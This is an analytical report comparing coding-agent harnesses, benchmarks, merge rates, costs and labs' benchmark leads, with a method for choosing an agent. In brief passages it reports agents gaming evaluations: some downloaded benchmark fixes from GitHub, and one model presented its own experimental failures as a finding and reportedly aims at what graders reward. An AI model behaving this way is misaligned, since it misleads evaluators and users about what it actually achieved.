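Scores vary between runs, so a harness comparison needs a rerun to compare against. For *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed.

On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, rerunning the same model in the same harness typically changed the pass-or-fail result on 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. No harness led across the seven models. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

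A single run can easily give a misleading comparison of harnesses. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 easier tasks, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent finished 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a gap that would have passed a standard significance test if they had run only that round.

The study found some real harness effects, but they didn't all favor the same harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses, apparently because it stopped when a reply hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

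This is the best-controlled study of the question, but its tasks are mostly bug fixes, and Opus 5.5 passed at least 93% of the larger set in every harness, which leaves little room for a harness to help. Harnesses may well matter more on long jobs. On Terminal-Bench 4, where a task can take hours, Li and colleagues found that Opus 5 scored from 30% to 57% depending on the harness. They scored only one run for each pairing of model and harness, but if reruns change 13% of outcomes there too, chance alone would typically produce a range of about 7 points across four runs, far less than the 27 they found.

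Some websites that track coding agents quote harness gaps of 20 points or more without a source. Those figures are unproven, and ordinary testing mistakes can produce gaps that large. In one study that Liu and Han cite, a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Web access can also distort the results. In Liu and Han's own early runs, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the real fix from GitHub, so they discarded those runs and cut off the network. Epoch AI points out another problem, which is that some harnesses adjust reasoning effort in ways that testers can't control.

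### Harness gaps and model gaps

The model matters far more than the harness when a strong model is compared with a weak one. Liu and Han cite the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, on which five harnesses differed by 4.9 points with the same model, while twelve models differed by 16.8 points in the same harness. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) found that a GLM model beat a DeepSeek model by an average of 12.7 points at making software run faster, while none of the differences between the three harnesses it tested were statistically significant.

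New models also tend to bring larger gains than new harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, moving Opus 4.7 from Terminus 2 to Claude Code added 3.6 points, while replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, released six weeks later, added 9.2. In another study that Liu and Han cite, 35 consecutive releases of one harness, with the model held fixed, brought no significant gain and nearly doubled token use.

Among the leading models, though, the harness can change which one scores higher. Li and colleagues found Opus 5 about 8 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra when both ran in OpenHands, and 30 points behind when both ran in Pi. A buyer can choose a different harness for each model, so neither comparison is a good guide. Astra led by 3 points with each model in its best harness, and by 6 with each in its maker's harness.

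The strongest evidence for large harness effects comes from *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style tasks in several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of the tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex. Few customers would run a Claude model in OpenAI's harness, so the gap is better evidence about mismatched pairs than about the products people buy. The harness made little difference to GLM-5.1, which scored within 1 point of 78.5% in all four harnesses tested.

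### Do labs gain by training models in their own harnesses?

A lab can train its model on sessions recorded in its own harness, so that the model learns that harness's tools and conventions. If this gives a large advantage, companies that only build harnesses will struggle to compete, because the best models will work best in their own labs' harnesses.

The clearest evidence comes from small open-weight models. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared several of them before and after training. One model, trained by Nebius on sessions from OpenHands, improved on SWE-bench Verified in every harness, but by very different amounts:

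| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 25.2% | 49.7% | 24.5 |
| Claude Code | 26.8% | 46.0% | 19.2 |
| OpenCode | 27.6% | 35.8% | 8.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0% | 20.4% | 6.4 |

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training ties a model to its harness, but some of their results fit this conclusion less neatly. SWE-Lego, which was trained on OpenHands sessions, gained more after training in mini-SWE-agent (from 8.0% to 37.6%) than in OpenHands (from 29.0% to 52.6%). In OpenCode, its score fell from 18.4% to 8.4% because OpenCode couldn't read the format of its tool requests. Part of the apparent dependence on a harness is therefore a formatting problem that a developer could fix with a translation layer.

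Li and colleagues cite a more direct test using Polar, a system that trains a model through an unmodified harness. Training raised the same model's score by 22.6 points in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the harness built by the model's own maker, probably because the model had already learned to work well there.

For the leading models, the advantage of using the maker's harness is small and inconsistent. The maker's harness won five of the six comparisons on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which proprietary models did best in their makers' products. But in Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra never did best in Codex, its maker's harness. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared makers' harnesses with a neutral one, deepagents, on 80 private tasks. Opus 4.8 did 1.25 points worse in its maker's harness and GPT-5.5 did 1.25 points better, but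 either difference could easily be due to chance.

A strong model may be good at working around unfamiliar tools. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, then separately removed the command line, then tried a year-old release. In each case, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hardest tasks. Labs may also train their models in many harnesses, which would make the models more adaptable and reduce any advantage they have in their own lab's harness.

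AI labs' claims about their own harnesses deserve some suspicion. According to Liu and Han, Z.ai advertises that its GLM model scores 2.4 points higher in Z.ai's own harness than in Claude Code. With one run on 445 tasks, Liu and Han could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points.

### Are harnesses interchangeable?

AI Central's *The Former Monopoly of Convenience* argues that harnesses have converged on the same technical standards, so a developer can switch models by editing one line of a configuration file. This is true of many popular harnesses, but a model that runs in a harness may still work badly there. Kimi's faulty edit requests and OpenCode's problem with Qwen both occurred in harnesses that accept models from many companies.

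Cost is the stronger objection. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three harnesses and found differences of at most 8 points in pass rate, but up to 40-fold differences in tokens per solved task. In imec's test, running GLM-5.3-Flash on rented hardware cost $22.80 for all 64 tasks in Codex and about $45 in Claude Code or Pi. (imec gives costs of $0.35 and $0.70 per solved task, but those are per attempt. Since only about half the attempts succeeded, the true figures are about $0.69 and $1.41.)

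Much of the cost comes from text that the harness sends with every call. Liu and Han measured 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But a harness with a short prompt can still use more tokens overall. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens.

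No harness is always the cheapest. The data company Databricks found Opus 4.8 about half as expensive in Pi as in Claude Code at similar quality, according to The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine*. But Arjmandi estimated that a different neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's own. A software update can also suddenly change which harness is cheapest. One release of Claude Code broke caching in imec's setup, and the share of input that came from the cache fell from 97% to 30%.

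So a company that cares mainly about pass rates can usually pick whichever popular harness its developers like, as long as it first tests that harness with the model it plans to use. A company that pays by the token should also measure the cost on its own work, and again after updates.

### What this means for Cursor and Cognition

Cursor and Cognition built their businesses on harnesses. The evidence suggests that a lab's own harness has no large built-in advantage with the lab's best model, which helps these companies somewhat. But it also suggests that they can't expect a large lead from harness engineering. They can compete on cost, choice of models and how pleasant the product is to use. Free harnesses such as Pi and OpenCode also offer low cost and a choice of models, which limits what a company can charge for them.

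Combining models may be a better opportunity. An entry called Copilot Fusion leads Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 4.1 table with 71.2%, ahead of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 at 65.8% each. If it mixes models from several companies, as the name suggests, a lab committed to its own models would find it awkward to copy. But the lead amounts to fewer than four tasks, and the scores don't account for cost.

By training a model, a harness maker can control its largest expense and try to fit the model to its product. Results for small open-weight models suggest that this can work by training an existing model further instead of building one from scratch. Thangarajah and colleagues trained a small open-weight model on just 576 successful Claude Code sessions, and it improved in other harnesses too. A smaller company could do the same with sessions from its own product, although beating the leading models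 this way would be much harder than improving a cheap one.

Cursor has gone further than Cognition toward using its own models, first with its low-cost Composer model and then by joining SpaceX, which trains the Grok models. Grok 4.5 scored 79.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Cursor's command-line tool, about level with Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. We can't tell how much Cursor's tool contributed to that score without one for Grok 4.5 in a neutral harness. Joining SpaceX also gives Cursor better access to models, since Amplifying lists a faster version of Grok 4.7 available through Cursor and SpaceX's own Grok Build. Cognition's Devin still relies on other labs' models.

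## Do the agents that win benchmarks do better in real work?

Benchmark results partly predict which agents do better in real work. When the research group Epoch AI tried leading models on its own staff's tasks, two models near the top of its benchmark index did the best work, but neither met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Small benchmark leads are a much less reliable guide, because the order of the leading agents can change with the type of task, the project and the person judging the result.

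### Merge rates on GitHub

The largest public record of coding agents' work is the pull requests they open on GitHub. Researchers compare agents by merge rate, the share of an agent's pull requests that projects accept, because it is easy to measure.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 33,596 pull requests from five agents, dated December 2024 to July 2025, all in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the same data to 7,156 closed pull requests from projects with permissive licenses, each with a review or comment from someone other than its creator. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) used 9,428 closed pull requests from 489 Python projects, up to November 20, 2025, and also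 estimated what each agent's merge rate would be in an average project.

| Agent | Ehsani and colleagues | Pinna and colleagues | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, raw | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, adjusted for project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 77.9% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.5% | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.9% | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 61.6% | 37.8% | 43.0% |
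| Copilot | 43.0% | 68.0% | 69.4% | 59.6% |

(The raw rates in the fourth column are calculated from the study's counts.)

Claude Code came out in February 2025 and the Codex agent in May, so these figures cover the first months of both products, when they ran on models several generations older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The studies can't show who leads now, but they show how much a merge rate depends on how researchers count it.

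Ehsani and colleagues count pull requests that are still open as failures, while the other two studies exclude them. This may explain part of Copilot's jump from 43.0% to 68.0%.

A bigger problem is that many users merge their own agent's work. A developer working alone can ask for a change, open a pull request and merge it a minute later without reading it, and that counts as a success for the agent. Pinna and colleagues' filter gives an idea of how common this is. It kept 30% of Claude Code's pull requests and between 37% and 47% of those from Cursor, Copilot and Devin, but only 9% of Codex's. The license rule removed some of them, but there is no obvious reason why it would remove a much larger share of Codex's. Probably most of Codex's pull requests were merged without anyone else commenting. After filtering, Codex's lead over Cursor shrinks from 17 points to 3.

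The filter also removes good changes that a maintainer read carefully and merged without comment. If Codex produced more of those than other agents did, the filtered figures understate how well it did compared with them.

Some projects also merge nearly everything, so an agent popular in those projects gets a high raw merge rate. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' statistical model gives each project its own baseline, which stops a few busy, lenient projects from dominating an agent's score. With this adjustment, Codex falls 16.5 points and Claude Code rises 8.5, which puts Claude Code first. Its lead over Copilot, Cursor and Devin is statistically significant, but its lead over Codex is not (p = 0.18).

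Mazloomzadeh and colleagues think this suggests stronger performance, since Claude Code's projects were also larger and more complex. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. Claude Code had only 219 pull requests, which the researchers found by searching for a credit line that users can delete. The project counts also imply that at most 60 of the 489 projects used more than one agent. In the rest, the model can't directly separate the effect of a good agent from that of a lenient project.

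The only consistent results across the four columns are that Codex is first or second and Devin is fourth or fifth. Devin ranks low partly because its data starts five months before Codex's. In the 11 weeks that Pinna and colleagues' data covers for all five agents, Devin's merge rate was 68.0%, the same as Copilot's. In March 2024, Devin had set a record on SWE-bench by solving 13.86% of the tasks, when the previous best was 1.96%. That record did not predict its merge rate a year later, by which time its competitors had newer models.

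### Why projects reject pull requests

A low merge rate sounds like a sign of bad code, but bad code is a minority of the reasons. Ehsani and colleagues took 600 rejected pull requests and sorted them by the main reason for rejection:

- 38% closed without any meaningful response from a human.
- 23% duplicated another pull request.
- 17% failed the project's automated tests or build.
- 3% had code that was wrong, and another 2% were incomplete.

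Most of the remaining pull requests added unwanted features, had pages that no longer existed, or were never meant to be merged, including some with "DO NOT MERGE" in the title. An agent's merge rate can therefore be lower because it works in neglected projects, or because its users request the same change three times and keep the best version.

Merge rates also don't measure how much work people put in before the merge. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe three Codex pull requests in a project called Kiln. One changed a test configuration and was merged within about a day. Another made a broad change and was merged after two weeks and several revisions. The third stayed open for five weeks before the developer closed it unfinished, saying Codex had done a decent job but "I had to fix a lot". A merge rate counts the first two equally as successes and the third as a complete failure.

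Merged code can still contain bugs. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number from humans and found that the agents' changes were about as likely to introduce a bug, or less likely, though most of the differences weren't significant. This is reassuring about merged code in general, but people probably give agents the easier jobs.

### An agent can win every category and still lose

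In Pinna and colleagues' data, projects merged 84.0% of routine maintenance changes but only 55.4% of changes meant to make software faster. That 29-point gap is larger than the 16-point gap between the highest and lowest overall rates of the five agents. Claude Code led on documentation and new features, Codex on bug fixes and restructuring code, and Cursor on writing tests, although the documentation and testing results are each based on fewer than 20 pull requests.

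When agents do different work, their overall rates can be badly misleading. Suppose a company gives two agents 100 tasks each:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 18 of 20 merged (90%) | 68 of 80 merged (85%) |
| New features | 48 of 80 merged (60%) | 11 of 20 merged (55%) |
| All tasks | 66 of 100 merged (66%) | 79 of 100 merged (79%) |

Agent A is 5 points better at both kinds of work but 13 points behind overall, because the company gives it most of the hard tasks. This is called Simpson's paradox. A similar effect may have lowered Claude Code's overall merge rate, since 52.5% of its pull requests were for new features, which are merged less often than average. The mix of tasks can't fully explain its gap with Codex, though, because Claude Code was also behind on bug fixes.

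Pinna and colleagues conclude that task type is a dominant factor in merge rates. That is right for most kinds of work, but not for bug fixes. Codex had a merge rate of 83.0% on bug fixes and Devin 45.6%, a gap of 37 points, larger than the whole spread between task types. A team that mainly wanted bugs fixed would have had good reason to care which agent it bought. Only six of the 64 comparisons between pairs of agents were statistically significant, and five of those concerned bug fixes.

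### Current models on real tasks

The most direct way to find out whether a model can do a job is to have it try the work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed that people pick tasks they do regularly and keep checking how well AI does them. In the first attempt, in February 2026, the AI agents failed every task.

Epoch then ran a larger test of the idea in October, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the points it would check in an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting 65% of those points on average. Epoch would still have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

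Some of the mistakes were serious. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. The agents did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding and data analysis, than on those that needed judgment.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's overall index of benchmark results.

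This result sounds worse for the models than it is. Epoch removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them, "no model passed" will stay true for a long time even as models take over more of the work. The test is also small and only partly about coding, so it is better evidence that high benchmark scores don't guarantee finished work than evidence of which coding agent to buy.

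OpenAI has published figures from its own research staff, who use its coding agents all day. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) relays them. The agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success varies enormously by type of work:

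| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The type of task can change the success rate of one company's agents by 54 points, far more than the few points that usually separate the leading agents on a benchmark. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved, so better models may not explain all of the rise since March.

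Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. One reason is that benchmark makers need tasks a computer can grade, which leaves out a lot of messy work. This is a good argument against using benchmark results to predict performance in real work, but it is less persuasive as evidence that progress is slow, because OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in well under a year. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail.

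### Similar quality at very different costs

Two smaller tests on realistic code suggest that leading models often differ more in cost than in quality.

Kryukov and Petrov (2026) run models on 21 real tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, with three attempts at each. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both passed 58 of 63 attempts. Fable 5.1 cost $75 in total and took a median of 5.4 minutes per attempt, while Opus 5 cost $120 and took 9.7 minutes. The older Fable 5 passed 57 attempts for $146. A table of pass rates alone would not show that Fable 5.1 cost about half as much as Fable 5.

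The news site VentureBeat tested four models on a program of about 8,400 lines that it uses to process survey responses. Its testers planted five kinds of bug and gave each model three attempts at each one. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* gives the results:

| Model | Attempts passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 of 15 | $89 | $8.90 |
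| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 15 | $29 | $3.22 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 of 15 | $10 | $2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 of 15 | $1 | $0.25 |

All four models fixed the easiest bug every time, and none fixed the hardest, in which two errors hid each other. Fable's lead of one attempt doesn't by itself show that it is the better model. In a second round, with the limit raised from 70 to 100 tool calls per attempt, Opus 5.5 also passed ten attempts, for about $33.

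These figures, which make DeepSeek look like a bargain, leave out the cost of having a person check each attempt. If checking takes 15 minutes at $80 an hour, it adds $20 to every attempt, whether it passes or fails. The cost per pass then becomes about $37 for Opus, $39 for Fable, $62 for Kimi and $75 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek is cheaper than Opus only if checking an attempt costs less than about $1.40, or roughly a minute of the person's time. That is realistic if good automated tests can do the checking, but not if someone has to read the code.

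### High scores and unhappy users

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is a good test because its benchmark scores and its reputation conflict. The blogger thezvi collected both in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra matches Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. In most of the charts OpenAI published, including FrontierCode 2.0, its new models have top scores similar to those of the best Claude models at a much lower price.

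User reports on Astra were mostly negative. The media company Every had its 30-person team try it on their usual work, including coding. Nobody who tried it switched back to it, and the team found it stopped too soon when asked to build a whole program. Other users liked it a lot, especially for mathematics and other hard, well-defined problems. Several people said they gave it narrow jobs under the direction of a Claude model, and one called it an excellent code reviewer but hadn't asked it to build anything.

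thezvi's explanation is that Astra is very good at solving problems and bad at working out what the user wanted. It also seems to aim for whatever an AI grader would score highly. If this is right, benchmarks would flatter it, because a benchmark task usually spells out what counts as success, while a developer typing a two-line request doesn't.

The evidence is anecdotal, and people with complaints may be more likely to post. Users accustomed to Claude may also write instructions that suit it. But a more systematic test supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks Astra first overall on 206 professional tasks across 11 fields, yet describes it as bad at software engineering. If the tasks are spread evenly across fields, fewer than 20 of them involve software, so this isn't strong evidence either. A team that looks only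 at the overall score could easily buy the wrong tool for programming.

### Do agents make developers faster?

A product can pass most of its benchmark tasks and still slow people down if they spend longer explaining, waiting and correcting than they would have spent writing the code. Randomized trials test for this by randomly assigning who gets AI help, or which tasks they get it on, and comparing how long the work takes.

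Early results on speed disagreed. Pinna and colleagues cite a study in which people using GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster, and a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR in which experienced developers were 19% slower with AI. The tools, people and tasks differed, so both results could be right. METR's speed result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. Its more lasting finding is that the developers believed AI had made them faster. A team that picks an agent by asking its developers which one feels fastest could make the same mistake.

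Speed gains can also fade. In another study that Pinna and colleagues cite, development sped up for about two months in projects that adopted Cursor and then returned to its earlier pace, while the added complexity and code warnings remained. A one-week trial would have been too short to show this.

None of these studies compared today's leading agents with one another, so they don't help much in choosing between them.

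### How a team can choose a product

A team gets the best evidence by testing agents on its own past tasks. Most teams can do this because they already have the original requests, the code as it was at the time, and records of how long the work took.

1. **Pick about 20 finished tasks.** The mix should match the team's usual work, because an agent that is good at documentation may be poor at bug fixes. Private and recent tasks are best, since the models are less likely to have seen the answers. Remove the later project history so that an agent can't look up the real fix.
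2. **Write one set of instructions for each task.** Write them the way a developer on the team normally would, including the vague parts, and give every agent the same text. Use the plan and reasoning effort that the team would pay for.
3. **Run each agent three times on each task.** A single run can make a lucky agent look reliable.
4. **Hide which agent did the work.** Agents leave signatures. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified Codex by branch names starting with "codex/" and Claude Code by a line crediting Claude as co-author. Someone should remove these and shuffle the changes before a developer who knows the code reviews them.
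5. **Record time as well as verdicts.** The reviewer accepts each change, corrects it or rejects it, and notes the minutes spent. A rejected change costs as much as it took a person to do the task originally.

Here is an invented example. A team runs two agents on 20 tasks, three times each, and values its developers' time at $90 an hour:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the team's automated tests | 50 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
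| Accepted unchanged | 36 | 33 |
| Accepted after corrections | 15 | 18 |
| Rejected | 9 | 9 |
| Charges for using the agent | $240 | $90 |
| Review time | 600 minutes | 840 minutes |
| Correction time | 300 minutes | 540 minutes |
| Time to do the rejected tasks by hand | 810 minutes | 810 minutes |
| Total cost | $2,805 | $3,375 |
| Cost per attempt | $46.75 | $56.25 |

Agent B passes more tests than Agent A and costs less than half as much to run, so it would rank higher on a typical leaderboard. But its changes take longer to read and need more correction, which makes Agent A $9.50 cheaper per attempt overall.

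The team should also check whether that difference could be luck. Averaging the three attempts at each task gives 20 cost differences between the agents, one per task. If these have a standard deviation of $24, the standard error is $24/√20, or about $5.40, and the 95% margin is about ±$11. The difference is then just short of statistically significant. Still, with no other information, Agent A is about 95% likely to be cheaper on tasks of this kind, which is good enough for choosing a tool.

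The test itself costs $3,750, which covers the agents' charges and 38 hours of reviewing and correcting all 120 changes. A team that gives its agent 100 tasks a week would save $950 a week and recover the money in about four weeks. A team with 20 tasks a week would need about 20 weeks, and by then both agents would probably be running on newer models. The smaller team is better off trying each agent once on ten tasks and looking only for large differences. If it finds none, it can choose the cheaper agent or the one its developers prefer.

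An important limit of a test on past tasks is that nobody steers the agent while it works. Developers who like to watch each step and intervene early should follow the test with a live trial of a few weeks, in which a coin toss decides which agent gets each new task. They will know which agent they are using, but they can record their time, and someone else can review the finished code without knowing which agent wrote it.

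## Do leads in agentic coding last from one release to the next?

Since late 2025, a model that took the lead on a coding test has typically stayed ahead for about a month before another lab matched it. A lab can stay ahead longer by releasing a stronger model before its rival catches up. OpenAI did this on terminal tasks from February to June 2026, and Anthropic has been ahead or level on a harder set of terminal tasks since June. But in both periods, the other lab was level or ahead on at least one other coding test.

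### Who led, release by release

In the table below, a model leads a test if it scores higher than every model available to customers from other labs. The lead ends when another lab's model comes within 2 points of its score or beats it.

The record starts in May 2025, when Anthropic reported that Claude 4 Opus scored 43.2% on the first version of Terminal-Bench. In *Terminal-Bench on the Claude 4 Model Card*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) called this the state of the art and noted that it was the lowest score in Anthropic's launch report. Version 2.0 came out in November 2025 with harder tasks, so later scores don't show how long that lead lasted.

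The lead passed between three labs in late 2025. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro quickly overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in mid-November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 on December 11. Opus 4.5 stayed ahead of GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, 80.9% to 80.0%, a difference of about five tasks out of 500.

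Google then held first place on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for a month. Unbiased AI Bench's *Terminal-Bench 2* dates Gemini 3 Pro's score of 69.4% to January 6, 2026, and Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* puts the previous record at 64.9%. Google's lead ended on February 5, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have held nearly every first place, apart from GitHub's Copilot Fusion on Terminal-Bench 4.1 in late November.

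Claude Fable 5 has the largest lead in the table. On APEX-SWE, a test that includes building and connecting software systems, it scored 20 points higher than Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 and 24 points higher than the best OpenAI model, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026).

| Model and date | Test and tester | Score | Lead over best listed rival, in points | Days until a rival matched it |
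|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus, May 2025 | Terminal-Bench 1.0, Anthropic | 43.2% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 24, 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, the labs | 80.9% | 4.7 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 17 (GPT-5.2) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, tested Jan 6, 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.0, public leaderboard | 69.4% | 4.5 (previous record) | 30 (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Feb 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, Snorkel AI | 79.1% | 5.2 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 112 (Opus 4.8) |
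| GPT-5.5, Apr 23 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, Terminal-Bench team | 83.4% | 9.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 47 (Fable 5) |
| Claude Fable 5, June 9 | APEX-SWE, Mercor | 65.5% | 24.0 (GPT-5.3-Codex) | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 26 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI | 88.8% | 5.4 (Fable 5) | 28 (Opus 5) |
| Claude Opus 5, July 24 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Snorkel AI | 53.9% | 16.6 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 41 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Sept 1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Snorkel AI | 57.9% | 16.1 (GLM-5.3) | 2 (GPT-6 Astra) |
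| GPT-6 Astra, Sept 3 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Snorkel AI | 58.2% | 0.3 (Fable 5.1) | Tied from the start |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sept 22 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Snorkel AI | 64.8% | 6.6 (GPT-6 Astra) | At least 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | FrontierSWE v2, Anthropic | 69.9% | 4.4 (GPT-6 Astra) | At most 16 (GPT-6.2 Astra, on FrontierCode 2.0) |

Some of these leads became visible only after the model's release. When Opus 5 came out in July, it tied with GPT-5.6 Sol at 67 on the Coding Agent Index and 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Opus 5's 16.6-point lead is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which the Terminal-Bench team released at the end of August.

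Release dates can also be unclear. Leaderboards date GPT-5.6 Sol to June 26, but Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* puts Sol's public release in early July, a little under two months before Astra's. Counted from the public release, Sol's lead lasted only about two weeks.

### How long a lead lasts

The median lead lasted 30 days, and the range was 2 to 112, across the nine leads with a known length. These figures take the two entries marked "at least" or "at most" and the Gemini test date at face value. The choice of test makes a big difference to individual leads. For example, if Terminal-Bench 2.1 were used for Opus 5, its lead would fall from 41 days to zero, though the median would only fall to 28.

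A lab's lead usually lasts longer than a single model's. OpenAI led on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for 124 days, from GPT-5.3-Codex in February until Fable 5 tied it in June. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 during that time, but none caught up. Anthropic then led on Terminal-Bench 4.0 for 86 days, was tied for 19, and led again after September 22.

These figures cover only models that customers could buy, and a lab may have a stronger one that it hasn't released widely. In April, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The reference page *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists it at 82%. At the time, OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4 was 75.1% in a specialized harness. R&D World (2026) lists Mythos Preview at 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro and GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. Anthropic probably had the stronger model during the second half of OpenAI's four-month lead but wasn't selling it to most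 customers.

Testers' scores for the same model also differ by more than most of the leads. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% when Vals AI ran it in the neutral Terminus 2 harness and 83.4% when the Terminal-Bench team ran it in Codex. According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), Anthropic measured about 81%, and OpenAI reported 88.0%. If OpenAI's figure is right, Fable 5 didn't catch up in June, and OpenAI led this test for 169 days, until Opus 5.

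The February comparison is even less certain. In Snorkel AI's results, GPT-5.3-Codex led Opus 4.6 on version 2.0 of the benchmark by 1.8 points when both models ran in Terminus 2, and by 15.3 points when each ran in its maker's harness. On the repaired version 2.1, the gaps were 4.7 and 9.0 points. All four gaps favor OpenAI, but the smallest would count as a tie in the table.

### When two tests have different leaders

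At least seven times in 2026, two coding tests had different labs in first place. Some of the scores below came out after the models did.

| When | Leader on one test | Leader on another test |
|---|---|---|
| January | Google by 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Anthropic by 0.9 on SWE-bench Verified |
| May | OpenAI by 9.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Anthropic by 1 on the Coding Agent Index |
| June | OpenAI by 0.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Anthropic by 24.0 on APEX-SWE |
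| Early July | OpenAI by 5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Anthropic by 7.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Late August | OpenAI by 1.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in Terminus 2 | Anthropic by 12.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| September | OpenAI by 7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in mini-SWE-agent | Anthropic by 1.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| November | OpenAI by 2.6 on SlopCode Bench | Anthropic by 3.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |

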